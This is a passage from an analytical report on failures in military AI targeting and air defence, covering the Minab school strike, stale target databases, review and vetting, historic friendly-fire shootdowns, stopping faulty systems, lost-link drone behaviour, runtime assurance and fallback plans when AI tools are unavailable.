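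Analysts had updated the entries for mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites until later. This is sensible for finding the enemy, because a missile launcher can move overnight. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same, so an old entry looks most trustworthy when the site is fixed.

Updating the targeting data for a whole country is slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff set out to update several thousand old entries, and the critical ones took more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was found to be 10 or 20 years old. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter changes by hand. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies".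 Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and MIDB is still authoritative under the targeting manual of April 2026.

### Confidence scores and out-of-range warnings

Many recognition systems attach a confidence score to each label. To check these scores, testers collect labels that scored around 90% and count how many were right. If about 90% were, the score is well calibrated and a user can reasonably spend more time on the low-scoring labels. The Air Force's "confidently wrong" targeting tool would have failed this test badly.

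An out-of-range warning alerts the user when an input is unlike the system's training data. One method compares the features the model extracts from a new image with those of the training images, and raises an alert when the distance between them exceeds a set threshold. Another runs several separately trained models on the same image and raises an alert when they disagree. Either might catch the snow in Ukraine or the tanks without turrets. The threshold has to be high enough to avoid constant alerts but low enough to catch unfamiliar images. The second method can also miss errors, because models trained on similar data can agree on the same wrong answer.

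Neither kind of warning is likely to have helped at Minab, because a two-storey building in a clear satellite image is an ordinary input for such software. A recognition model could correctly identify a building at those coordinates with 99% confidence without detecting who was inside. Users who see "99%" beside a target need to know what the number measures, or they could easily mistake confidence about a shape for confidence about a military purpose.

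### Comparison with an independent source

One source is independent of another if it can be right when the other is wrong. A new photograph is independent of an old database entry, but a briefing slide copied from the entry is not, even if it has a different author and logo.

Suppose three sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a building. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still one in ten. Software that merges many feeds makes such copying hard to see, because three matching symbols on a map could all come from one entry in MIDB. The user has to be able to trace each symbol to its origin.

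At Minab, almost any outside source would have raised a doubt. The school had a website and, Reuters found, a listing in an Iranian business directory. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person, the Los Angeles Times reports. The Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June 2026. Such a check would be inexpensive, but an enemy who knew about it could register a missile depot online as a primary school, and many real schools and clinics have no online presence. A mismatch is therefore a good reason for someone to review a target, but not for software to clear or cancel it automatically.

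Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work, who said the functions had already caught some anomalies. How much they can catch will depend on which records they can access. If they check only the target's own file, they may find contradictions inside it but would not find a remark that an analyst had left in a separate tool in 2019.

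### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch the first reviewer's mistakes, such as misreading a coordinate or mistaking a bus for a launcher. This works best when the second reviewer gives an answer before seeing the first reviewer's. A reviewer who opens a file already marked "confirmed" is likely to look for reasons to agree.

In an invented example, a headquarters has 1,000 nominated targets, of which 98% are right, so 20 are wrong. Reviewing each target for five minutes takes about 83 hours. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors, they find 14 and miss 6. A second review by people with their own evidence would catch 70% of those 6, leaving about 2.

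Now suppose that 15 of the 20 errors come from a stale database that every reviewer relies on. The reviewers can catch only the other 5, which are ordinary slips, however carefully they read. If *s* is the number of errors from the shared database and *k* is the number of rounds of review, the average number of errors left is *s* + (20 − *s*) × 0.3ᵏ. More rounds reduce only the second term, so the *s* database errors remain.

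| Rounds of review | Reviewer-hours | Errors left if every reviewer has separate, current evidence | Errors left if 15 come from a shared stale database | Errors left if all 20 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 6 | 16.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 167 | 1.8 | 15.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 250 | 0.5 | 15.1 | 20 |

A headquarters could catch more errors in less time by checking the targets most likely to be out of date more closely. Suppose that all 15 stale entries are among the 150 targets with the oldest records in built-up areas. Staff review the full list once, as before, and then spend half an hour on each of those 150, finding a new image and searching public sources. This adds 75 hours, for a total of about 158. If the extra check also catches 70% of errors, 4.5 stale entries remain, plus 1.5 other errors that the ordinary review misses. The total is 6 errors, compared with about 15 after three rounds of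 approval that take 250 hours.

Reviewers also wrongly hold some good targets. If they hold 5% of the 980 good targets, they will hold 49 along with the 14 bad ones, so more than three-quarters of their objections will be unfounded. A commander in a hurry could easily conclude that the reviewers are a nuisance, which is a reason to decide beforehand what happens to a target that someone has questioned.

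Minab was close to the last column of the table. Many people reviewed the site, but as far as anyone has reported, they all started from the same classification. Legal review may not have added much independence either. Military Times writes that Claude, inside Maven, drafts automated legal justifications for strikes. A lawyer who reads a justification that software drafted from the target's file is seeing the same evidence in a different form. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

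### Target vetting

Target vetting is a formal check on the intelligence behind a target. In the American system, each site in the target database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for Minab was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff. Staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it.

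Once there is a target list, the commander may order vetting, which American doctrine calls an "optional process". Officials review any new imagery and any disagreements about what the site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Central Command vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started the optional process. Three people who know how vetting works told the Post that older targets may not have gone through it again, given the speed and scale of the operation.

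Of all these checks, vetting comes closest to addressing the kind of error made at Minab, because it tests the classification that other reviewers take for granted. But the vetting team can discuss only the disagreements it knows about, and it might also have missed the 2019 remarks. A new photograph would probably have been enough to reveal the error if somebody had compared it with the old label.

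Albergotti reports that human reviewers normally look at a target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare older and newer images and find changes. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The order seems backwards, because a reviewer has to suspect a change before using the tool that finds changes. Spotting changes against a known baseline is one of the two jobs for which SCSP considers computer vision mature, so a headquarters could run the comparison on every fixed target first and have people concentrate on the sites that had changed.

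Responsibility for this is spread widely. The New York Times (2026) reported that many officers would have had a duty to verify the data, and that some information goes unverified in the opening days of a war. A long chain of review may be weaker than a short one if each office can assume that another has checked. No civilian-protection specialist looked at the site either. Staff cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven in its early days, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting was a moribund career field, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

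### After the first strike

A force that has made one mistake of this kind may have similar mistakes elsewhere on the same target list. The American military assesses the results of a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen reports that the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike and pointed to American responsibility. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third.

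Cohen's sources said that Central Command had also "locked down" what investigators learned from interviewing the people involved, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the failures went back years and needed more examination. That is a fair reason to take time assigning fault, but it doesn't explain why planners could not have been given a one-page warning in the first week about old entries for fixed sites. American forces had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month.

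The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In October, advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, were telling staff that the report would not be released until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon says that the investigation is continuing. On 22 November the government had still not given a cause for the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that draws on The Atlantic. According to the Los Angeles Times, UN investigators concluded in September that American forces had not taken every feasible step to check what the building was before attacking it, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime.

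### Correct data on the USS *Vincennes*

In an earlier disaster a short distance away, a ship's crew misjudged an aircraft despite having accurate data. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. They showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code.

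One crew member reported a military code. Fogarty's investigators thought he might have picked up the signal of another aircraft, still at the airfield the airliner had left. After that report, others in the control room took the airliner for a fighter, and one of them called out that it was descending while the altitude on the consoles was rising. The investigators attributed this to stress and to the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit what they already expected, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment".

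Unlike the reviewers at Minab, who apparently read a wrong record correctly, the crew of the *Vincennes* had the right data and misread it. An independent source would therefore have helped only if somebody had looked at it without preconceptions. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, far too little for anything like target vetting. Fogarty's inquiry instead recommended changing the equipment so that the large screens the senior officers watched could show altitude, which crew members had had to read from small displays and call out.

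## Stopping a system and taking back control

A crew that suspects a fault may have even less time than the captain of the *Vincennes* had, so they need to know beforehand what to do and in what order. They can act before finding the cause, but their first actions should be quick, and easy to reverse in case the suspicion is wrong.

### From hold fire to restart

The first step is to stop the shooting. American air-defence doctrine has two similar-sounding orders for this. "Cease fire" means that a unit stops firing at a target but keeps tracking it, and missiles already in flight may continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order under which the unit also tries to destroy its missiles in flight. With a targeting tool such as Maven, the equivalent is to stop passing on its recommendations and call off any strikes not yet launched.

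The crew then change to a more manual mode. *Patriot Wars*, by the Army psychologist Hawley (2017), describes two modes on the Patriot missile-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Switching to semi-automatic helps only if the operator has information other than the label they have begun to doubt.

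Next, the crew isolate the faulty part. A battery that puts a false track on a shared network can mislead ships and aircraft far away. But disconnecting the battery would cut its crew off from everyone else's information. It is usually better to switch off one function, such as automatic classification, and keep the radio and the shared picture.

Anyone who finds a fault in a system needs to warn its other users, including those who are off shift. In December 2024, new operators came on shift aboard the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* without knowing that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship then shot down an American jet.

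Somebody also has to save the system's logs before a reboot, which may erase them. Fogarty's inquiry into the *Vincennes* depended on such recordings. For an AI system, a useful record includes the inputs, the output, the software version, what was on the screen and what the operator did. A language model may respond differently to the same input, so investigators cannot count on reproducing its mistake.

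Finally, somebody must decide when to restart the system, ideally not the person under most pressure to resume. Whoever decides needs to know what caused the fault, or have a way around it, and must know exactly what the system will do when it comes back on. A crew under missile attack can't wait for a distant headquarters to answer, so orders should specify in advance when a local commander may restart the system without approval.

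### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

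The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They checked the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a radio signal with a code, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

The board found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered the many types in use worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado beginning its descent matched them. The aircraft's IFF had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but it had never loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

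The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if it had been a missile.

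US Central Command's investigators found that the battery crew had acted within their procedures and rules, and its officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British finding is broader and more useful for prevention, because transponders will sometimes fail and a battery should not treat a missing signal from a descending aircraft as strong evidence of an attack.

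The second shootdown followed an attempt to make the system safer. After the Tornado was shot down, Hawley writes, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the software in automatic mode, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the missile neared its target's expected position, its seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile killed the pilot.

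The standby setting worked as a pause, but the order to end it was in effect an order to fire. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. A clearer procedure would have required the crew to leave automatic mode before anyone readied a launcher.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he was not a neutral judge. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also concluded that the operating procedures were too automatic for the conditions in Iraq and called for more operator control. It added that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises.

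The Army later added oversight to its firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. The British board's reviewer recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in Patriot tests when events did not follow the script.

### Stopping, limiting or continuing

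After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. The units then needed specific permission for each shot, and a ballistic missile can arrive before permission is given. Hawley says that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. Patriot had engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

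Patriot looked far more dangerous when its friendly-fire accidents were compared with its engagements than with all coalition flights. Friendly aircraft accounted for two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. When dozens of batteries are tracking that many flights, even a very rare error will eventually kill someone.

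An invented example shows how the right choice depends on the threat. A battery has a suspected fault that will take engineers 12 hours to fix. In automatic mode, the battery stops 80% of enemy missiles, but the fault gives it a 50% chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft with two people on board. If the crew must approve each shot, the battery stops only 50% of enemy missiles, but the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft drops to 5%. Each enemy missile that gets through kills ten people on average. The expected number of deaths is 10*m*(1 − *s*) + 2*f*, where *m* is the number of missiles expected during the repair, *s* is the share stopped and *f* is the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft.

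| Enemy missiles expected during the repair | Switched off | Crew approve each shot | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 deaths | 2.6 deaths | 2.0 deaths |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.01 |

Under heavy attack, the least bad choice is to leave the faulty system in automatic mode. When an attack is unlikely, the battery should be off. In cases between these two, the crew should approve each shot. A real commander would have only rough guesses for these numbers, but could still use them to tell whether the decision is close.

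Limiting what a system can fire at, or where, is often better than slowing down every shot. A commander can restrict it to objects on ballistic paths, which aircraft do not follow, or block it from firing into certain parts of the sky. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. The software has to support such limits, though. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode was that operators could do little except turn it on or off.

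Stopping a decision-support system usually causes delay rather than a loss of protection. Pausing Maven before the first strikes on Iran would have forced planners to delay part of the attack or build the target list more slowly. That is easier to accept when the target is a fixed building than when it is a launcher about to fire. Continuing to use a system is reasonable when the fault is minor and everyone knows about it, such as a map that shows the wrong name for one unit.

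### What is left of sixty seconds

A missile that a radar first sees 60 km away, travelling at 1 km per second, will arrive in 60 seconds. The operator gets only part of that minute. The time left for human judgment is

*t* = (*R* − *d*)/*v* − *a* − *b* − *c* − *d*/*u*

Here *R* is the distance at which the radar first detects the threat, *v* is the threat's speed, *d* is the closest distance at which an interception is safe, and *u* is the interceptor's average speed. The radar takes *a* seconds to establish a track, the computer takes *b* seconds to classify and display it, and the launcher takes *c* seconds to fire.

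Suppose the radar first detects the threat at 60 km and the interception must happen at least 10 km away. The threat reaches that point after 50 seconds. If the radar takes 8 seconds, the display 4 and the launcher 3, and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to fly out, the operator has 25 seconds to decide. Each kilometre of lost radar range reduces this by one second, so detection at 40 km leaves only 5 seconds. If the crew want time to fire a second interceptor after seeing the first one miss, and that takes another 15 seconds, the operator has only 10 seconds even when the radar detects the threat at 60 km.

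Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. Five seconds would let an alert operator stop an obvious mistake, but it is not enough time to check a target with anyone else. The exemption for defensive systems is probably unavoidable, given the arithmetic above, but it would exclude many of the weapons whose operators have the least time.

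The operator also needs to understand what is going on. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army general in charge of air-defence training asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley replied, in effect, that people are very bad at this. Operators who passively monitor a system notice abnormal events later and respond more slowly, because they first have to work out what the system has been doing.

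Experiments with self-driving cars give some idea of how long people take to regain control. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers who were asked to take over without urgency took about 2 to 26 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed some 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before their steering was steady again, so a hand on the wheel is a poor measure of regained control. These figures don't transfer directly to air defence. Soldiers have the advantage of working in trained teams, but a Patriot operator may have to make sense of dozens of tracks, whereas a driver can see most of what matters by looking up.

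Twenty-five seconds might be enough only for an operator who has been following the air picture. The practical solution is to involve operators before the countdown begins, for example by having them identify aircraft during quiet periods and alerting them to an unusual track before it becomes a threat.

### The USS *Gettysburg* and later friendly fire

In December 2024, the *Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea when it fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18s within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile missed its target by one or two aircraft lengths. The ship had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

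A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). An immediate order would have come too late for the first jet but might have prevented the second launch. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that some cease-fire calls went unheard or were ignored.

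Faulty equipment contributed to the incident. The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, and Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. A radar aircraft overhead also had problems, and the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier. An officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem came partly from software and also affected other ships. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system.

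A person, not the automation, decided to fire. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators blamed the commanding officer most heavily and called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only human and organisational causes, including too little joint training and crew members who did not back each other up forcefully enough. It leaves out the software problem, which the Navy thought serious enough to fix across the fleet.

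Much less is known about the 2026 losses. On 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggests missile batteries on the ground. But sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, which would mean a pilot fired. According to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), public information still did not fully explain the misidentification by late September.

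On 4 December, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected over the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the preliminary assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). A full investigation is under way. An unnamed official told reporters that near misses of this kind were common in the strait because American aircraft have to fly close to incoming drones and missiles (*Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16*, IBTimes UK, 2026).

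No published finding identifies machine learning as a cause. Patriot and Aegis follow rules that programmers wrote, so engineers can trace why a particular input produced a particular classification. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that this is much harder with a trained model. The 2003 and 2024 cases are therefore good evidence about tired crews, missing information and unclear orders, but little evidence about how a modern recognition model would fail in the same situations.

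### When the radio link is lost

A person cannot stop an uncrewed vehicle that has lost its radio link, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon without a link must break off its attack if it can't finish within its limits.

| What the vehicle does | When this makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loiters until the link returns | The interruption is likely to be short and the area is safe | It runs out of fuel or the enemy shoots it down |
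| Returns by a stored route | Navigation still works | The enemy follows it to the launch site, or friendly forces mistake it for an attacker |
| Lands or stops where it is | The ground or water below is empty | The enemy captures it, or it becomes an obstacle |
| Aborts the attack | The target is uncertain or civilians may be near | The target escapes |
| Continues to a target already chosen | An operator has just confirmed the target | The scene changes and nobody can call off the strike |

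No option is safe everywhere, as the US Navy learned when its drone boats idled off California. A stored route can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from following its return procedure. It strayed into restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control.

An enemy can also cause a lost link on purpose. If every drone of one type turns for home when jammed, a jammer can defeat an attack without shooting anything down. False satellite-navigation signals could then send the drones to the wrong place. Designers can make such attacks harder by having the drone cross-check its position with a camera and by changing the stored response for each mission. The crew also need to know which response they have loaded, since a friendly air-defence battery on the return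 route may otherwise fire at their drone.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, autonomy often takes over when a drone loses its link to the pilot. Small attack drones tend to lose their signal in the last few hundred metres, when hills or buildings block the radio and the drone comes close to a jammer protecting the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the video while the link still works. Software stores the patch of the image around that mark, finds the best match in each new frame, and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre, which it can do without radio or satellite navigation.

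Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. If attempts are independent and each drone has the same chance of hitting, a unit would need about 1.3 or 1.4 drones per hit on average, down from between five and ten. Even if the true gain is half as large, it would explain why Ukrainian units want the technology.

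The figures do not come from a controlled trial, however. Hit rates vary with the pilot's skill, weather, jamming and the type of target, and units may save guided drones for the attacks most likely to succeed. A hit means only that the drone struck what the pilot had marked. If the pilot marked a civilian truck by mistake, better guidance would make the mistake more likely to kill someone.

The tracker can also lose the target behind smoke or trees, or switch to a similar vehicle parked beside it. The scene can change, too, between the pilot's decision and the strike. At 100 km per hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, but a lock from 2 km away leaves 72 seconds, long enough for a bus to drive up. A cautious design would limit how far the drone may fly after losing its link, and make it break off the attack if the tracker's match to the target becomes poor. It would also prevent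 the software from choosing a replacement target by itself, because that would turn the fallback into an autonomous weapon.

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest operational argument for autonomy, but warns that the risk of an unintended attack is highest when nobody can recall the weapon. Terminal guidance, in which the weapon steers itself during the last part of its flight, is a fairly limited use of autonomy to deal with lost communications, as long as a person chose the target a few seconds earlier.

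### Handing over to a simpler controller

Some failures develop too fast for any person to stop. Engineers can deal with a few of these through runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a complicated controller and switches control to a simpler one before the vehicle is in danger. The complicated controller might be a trained model that nobody can fully verify. The backup does much less, perhaps only levelling the wings and climbing, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly.

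They first define a safe set *S*, such as all positions at least 50 metres above the ground. Let *x′* be the state the vehicle will be in at the monitor's next check if the main controller stays in charge. Let *φ*(*τ*, *x′*) be its predicted state *τ* seconds later if the backup takes over at that point. The monitor switches to the backup now if

*φ*(*τ*, *x′*) ∉ *S* for some *τ* between 0 and *T*

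At each check, the monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over one check later. If not, the monitor hands over control now, while the backup can still keep the vehicle safe. The prediction time *T* must be long enough for the backup to reach a condition it can maintain, such as a steady climb above the surrounding hills. Engineers also add a margin for sensor and prediction errors.

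The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the American F-16 fighter works on this principle, although the main controller in this case is usually the pilot. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014, and it has saved more than ten pilots, including a student who passed out in a hard turn.

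A simplified calculation shows when the system would take over. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second. If rolling upright takes 1.5 seconds, the aircraft loses about 265 metres before it starts to pull up. In a 5 *g* pull, about 1 *g* offsets the aircraft's weight and the other 4 *g* bends its path into a curve with a radius of roughly 250²/(4 × 9.8), or 1,600 metres. The aircraft loses about another 470 metres as it levels out on that curve. With the 50-metre margin, the system has to act at nearly 800 metres.

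Designers made the ground-collision avoidance system wait until almost the last moment to act, because military pilots sometimes fly low on purpose and would switch it off if it kept interrupting safe flying. That is a sensible compromise for ground collisions, which a computer can predict well from speed, position and a good map.

The same method can keep a drone inside a permitted area or away from a friendly ship. But the backup is safe only in the conditions its designers considered. The distance rule that sent the L3Harris drone boat away from its towboat did not account for a rope. Runtime assurance also works only if sensors can measure whether the system is within its safe set. A monitor can check whether a drone is inside a mapped area, but to check whether the building below is a barracks, it would need better information than the system it is monitoring.

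## Carrying on when the AI is unavailable

A headquarters that has switched off a faulty AI system, or lost a working one, must still carry out its mission. Armed forces have long planned for a similar problem, the loss of radio contact. A communications plan names a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency means of communication, together known as PACE. A patrol might use an encrypted radio first, then a satellite phone, then a civilian mobile phone with code words, then a coloured flare. The patrol and its headquarters both know the order, so if the radio fails, each can guess what the other will try next.

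### A fallback plan for a headquarters

The same habit works for software. Suppose a headquarters normally uses Maven with a language model running in a distant data centre. Its alternate is another language model on the same platform. Its contingency is a smaller model on a server in the building or, if no model works, conventional software such as databases, spreadsheets and digital maps. In an emergency, the staff use paper maps, voice and written logs. The entries below, including the times, are illustrative.

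| Fallback | Data to keep ready | People and skills | Who may order the switch | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate: another language model | Live feeds, saved prompts, test questions with known answers | Staff who have worked with both models | Shift leader | No reply for 10 minutes, or wrong answers to the test questions |
| Contingency: a model on a local server | Copies of key documents, refreshed every 12 hours | A technician on each shift | Shift leader | Data-centre link down for 30 minutes |
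| Contingency: conventional software | Target lists and unit positions in ordinary files | Analysts who can search records and compare images unaided | Operations officer, who also shortens the day's target list | No usable model |
| Emergency: maps, voice and paper | Printed maps, dated lists of units, protected sites and radio frequencies | People who can plot positions, keep a log and carry messages | Anyone on duty | No power or no network |

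The plan should set a numerical threshold for switching to backup procedures, because systems often fail gradually and staff tend to keep waiting for them to recover. Someone in the room should have the authority to make the switch, since a shift leader who must first get a general's approval will lose much of the time the plan was meant to save.

People are probably harder to keep ready than data, because manual skills fade without use. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one Pentagon official says that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official reasonably wants people to learn the tools, but an office that follows the rule strictly will never practise the bottom half of this table.

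A fallback helps only if it survives whatever disabled the system it replaces. A second model in the same data centre is no use after a fire there. A printed target list remains usable after a data-centre fire or during jamming, but it will contain any errors that were in the database when staff printed it, such as a school listed as a barracks.

Copies also go out of date. If they are refreshed every 12 hours, a copy may be 12 hours old when the link fails and 84 hours old at the end of a three-day outage. It will still be useful for locating bridges and hospitals, but nearly useless for finding a mobile missile launcher. Each printed page therefore needs to show the date of its information as well as the date of printing.

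### What Maven's processing rates imply

The reported gains from Maven give a rough idea of how much less work a headquarters could do without it. Manson gives figures of 1,000 targets a day without a language model and 5,000 with one. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who put the number at fewer than 100 a day before computer vision.

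| What still works | Targets processed per day | Share of the top rate | Over a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision and a language model | 5,000 | 100% | 15,000 |
| Computer vision only | 1,000 | 20% | 3,000 |
| Neither | Fewer than 100 | Under 2% | Fewer than 300 |

These claims about capacity appear to rest on one official's account in Manson's book. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or roughly 342 a day. At that pace, a force would need to process about 1,026 targets during a three-day outage. With computer vision alone, it could process nearly three times that many; with neither tool, it could process less than a third. On the opening day, when there were more than 1,000 targets, a force with computer vision alone would have had no spare capacity.

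On these figures, a force could lose its language model and still carry out an average day's strikes. But it is unclear what the official counted as processing a target. If staff process ten candidates for every one they strike, they would have to process about 3,420 on an average day, and losing the language model would greatly reduce the number of strikes the force could carry out.

The bottom row may also be too optimistic, because the old rate came from a force with enough people to work by hand. A 20-person cell using Maven matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 people. If output by hand is proportional to staff, the smaller cell would manage about 1% of its usual work after losing the system. A force that cuts its targeting staff because the software is fast also reduces how much it can do without the software.

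### Lowering the tempo

A commander who has lost both tools may be tempted to keep striking 342 targets a day, though staff can properly check only 100 of them. In the earlier example of the reviewers, 2% of nominated targets were wrong and a proper check caught 70% of those. At those rates, over three days, 726 of the 1,026 targets would go unchecked and about 16 wrong ones would be struck. If staff could check all 1,026, about 6 wrong ones would be struck. If the commander instead cut the list to the 300 that staff can check, about 2 would be.

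Keeping up the pace would therefore raise the share of strikes on wrong targets from 0.6% to about 1.6%. The true figure could easily be higher, because tired people using an unfamiliar method make new mistakes.

Slowing down is also risky, since a launcher left alone may fire. The commander therefore has to choose which 300 targets matter most. Launchers preparing to fire come first, and most fixed sites can wait. Staff can also use targets they vetted before the outage, provided somebody checks whether anything has changed since. A high strike count may also be less useful than it seems. Steckler observes that the much greater speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran did not bring strategic success.

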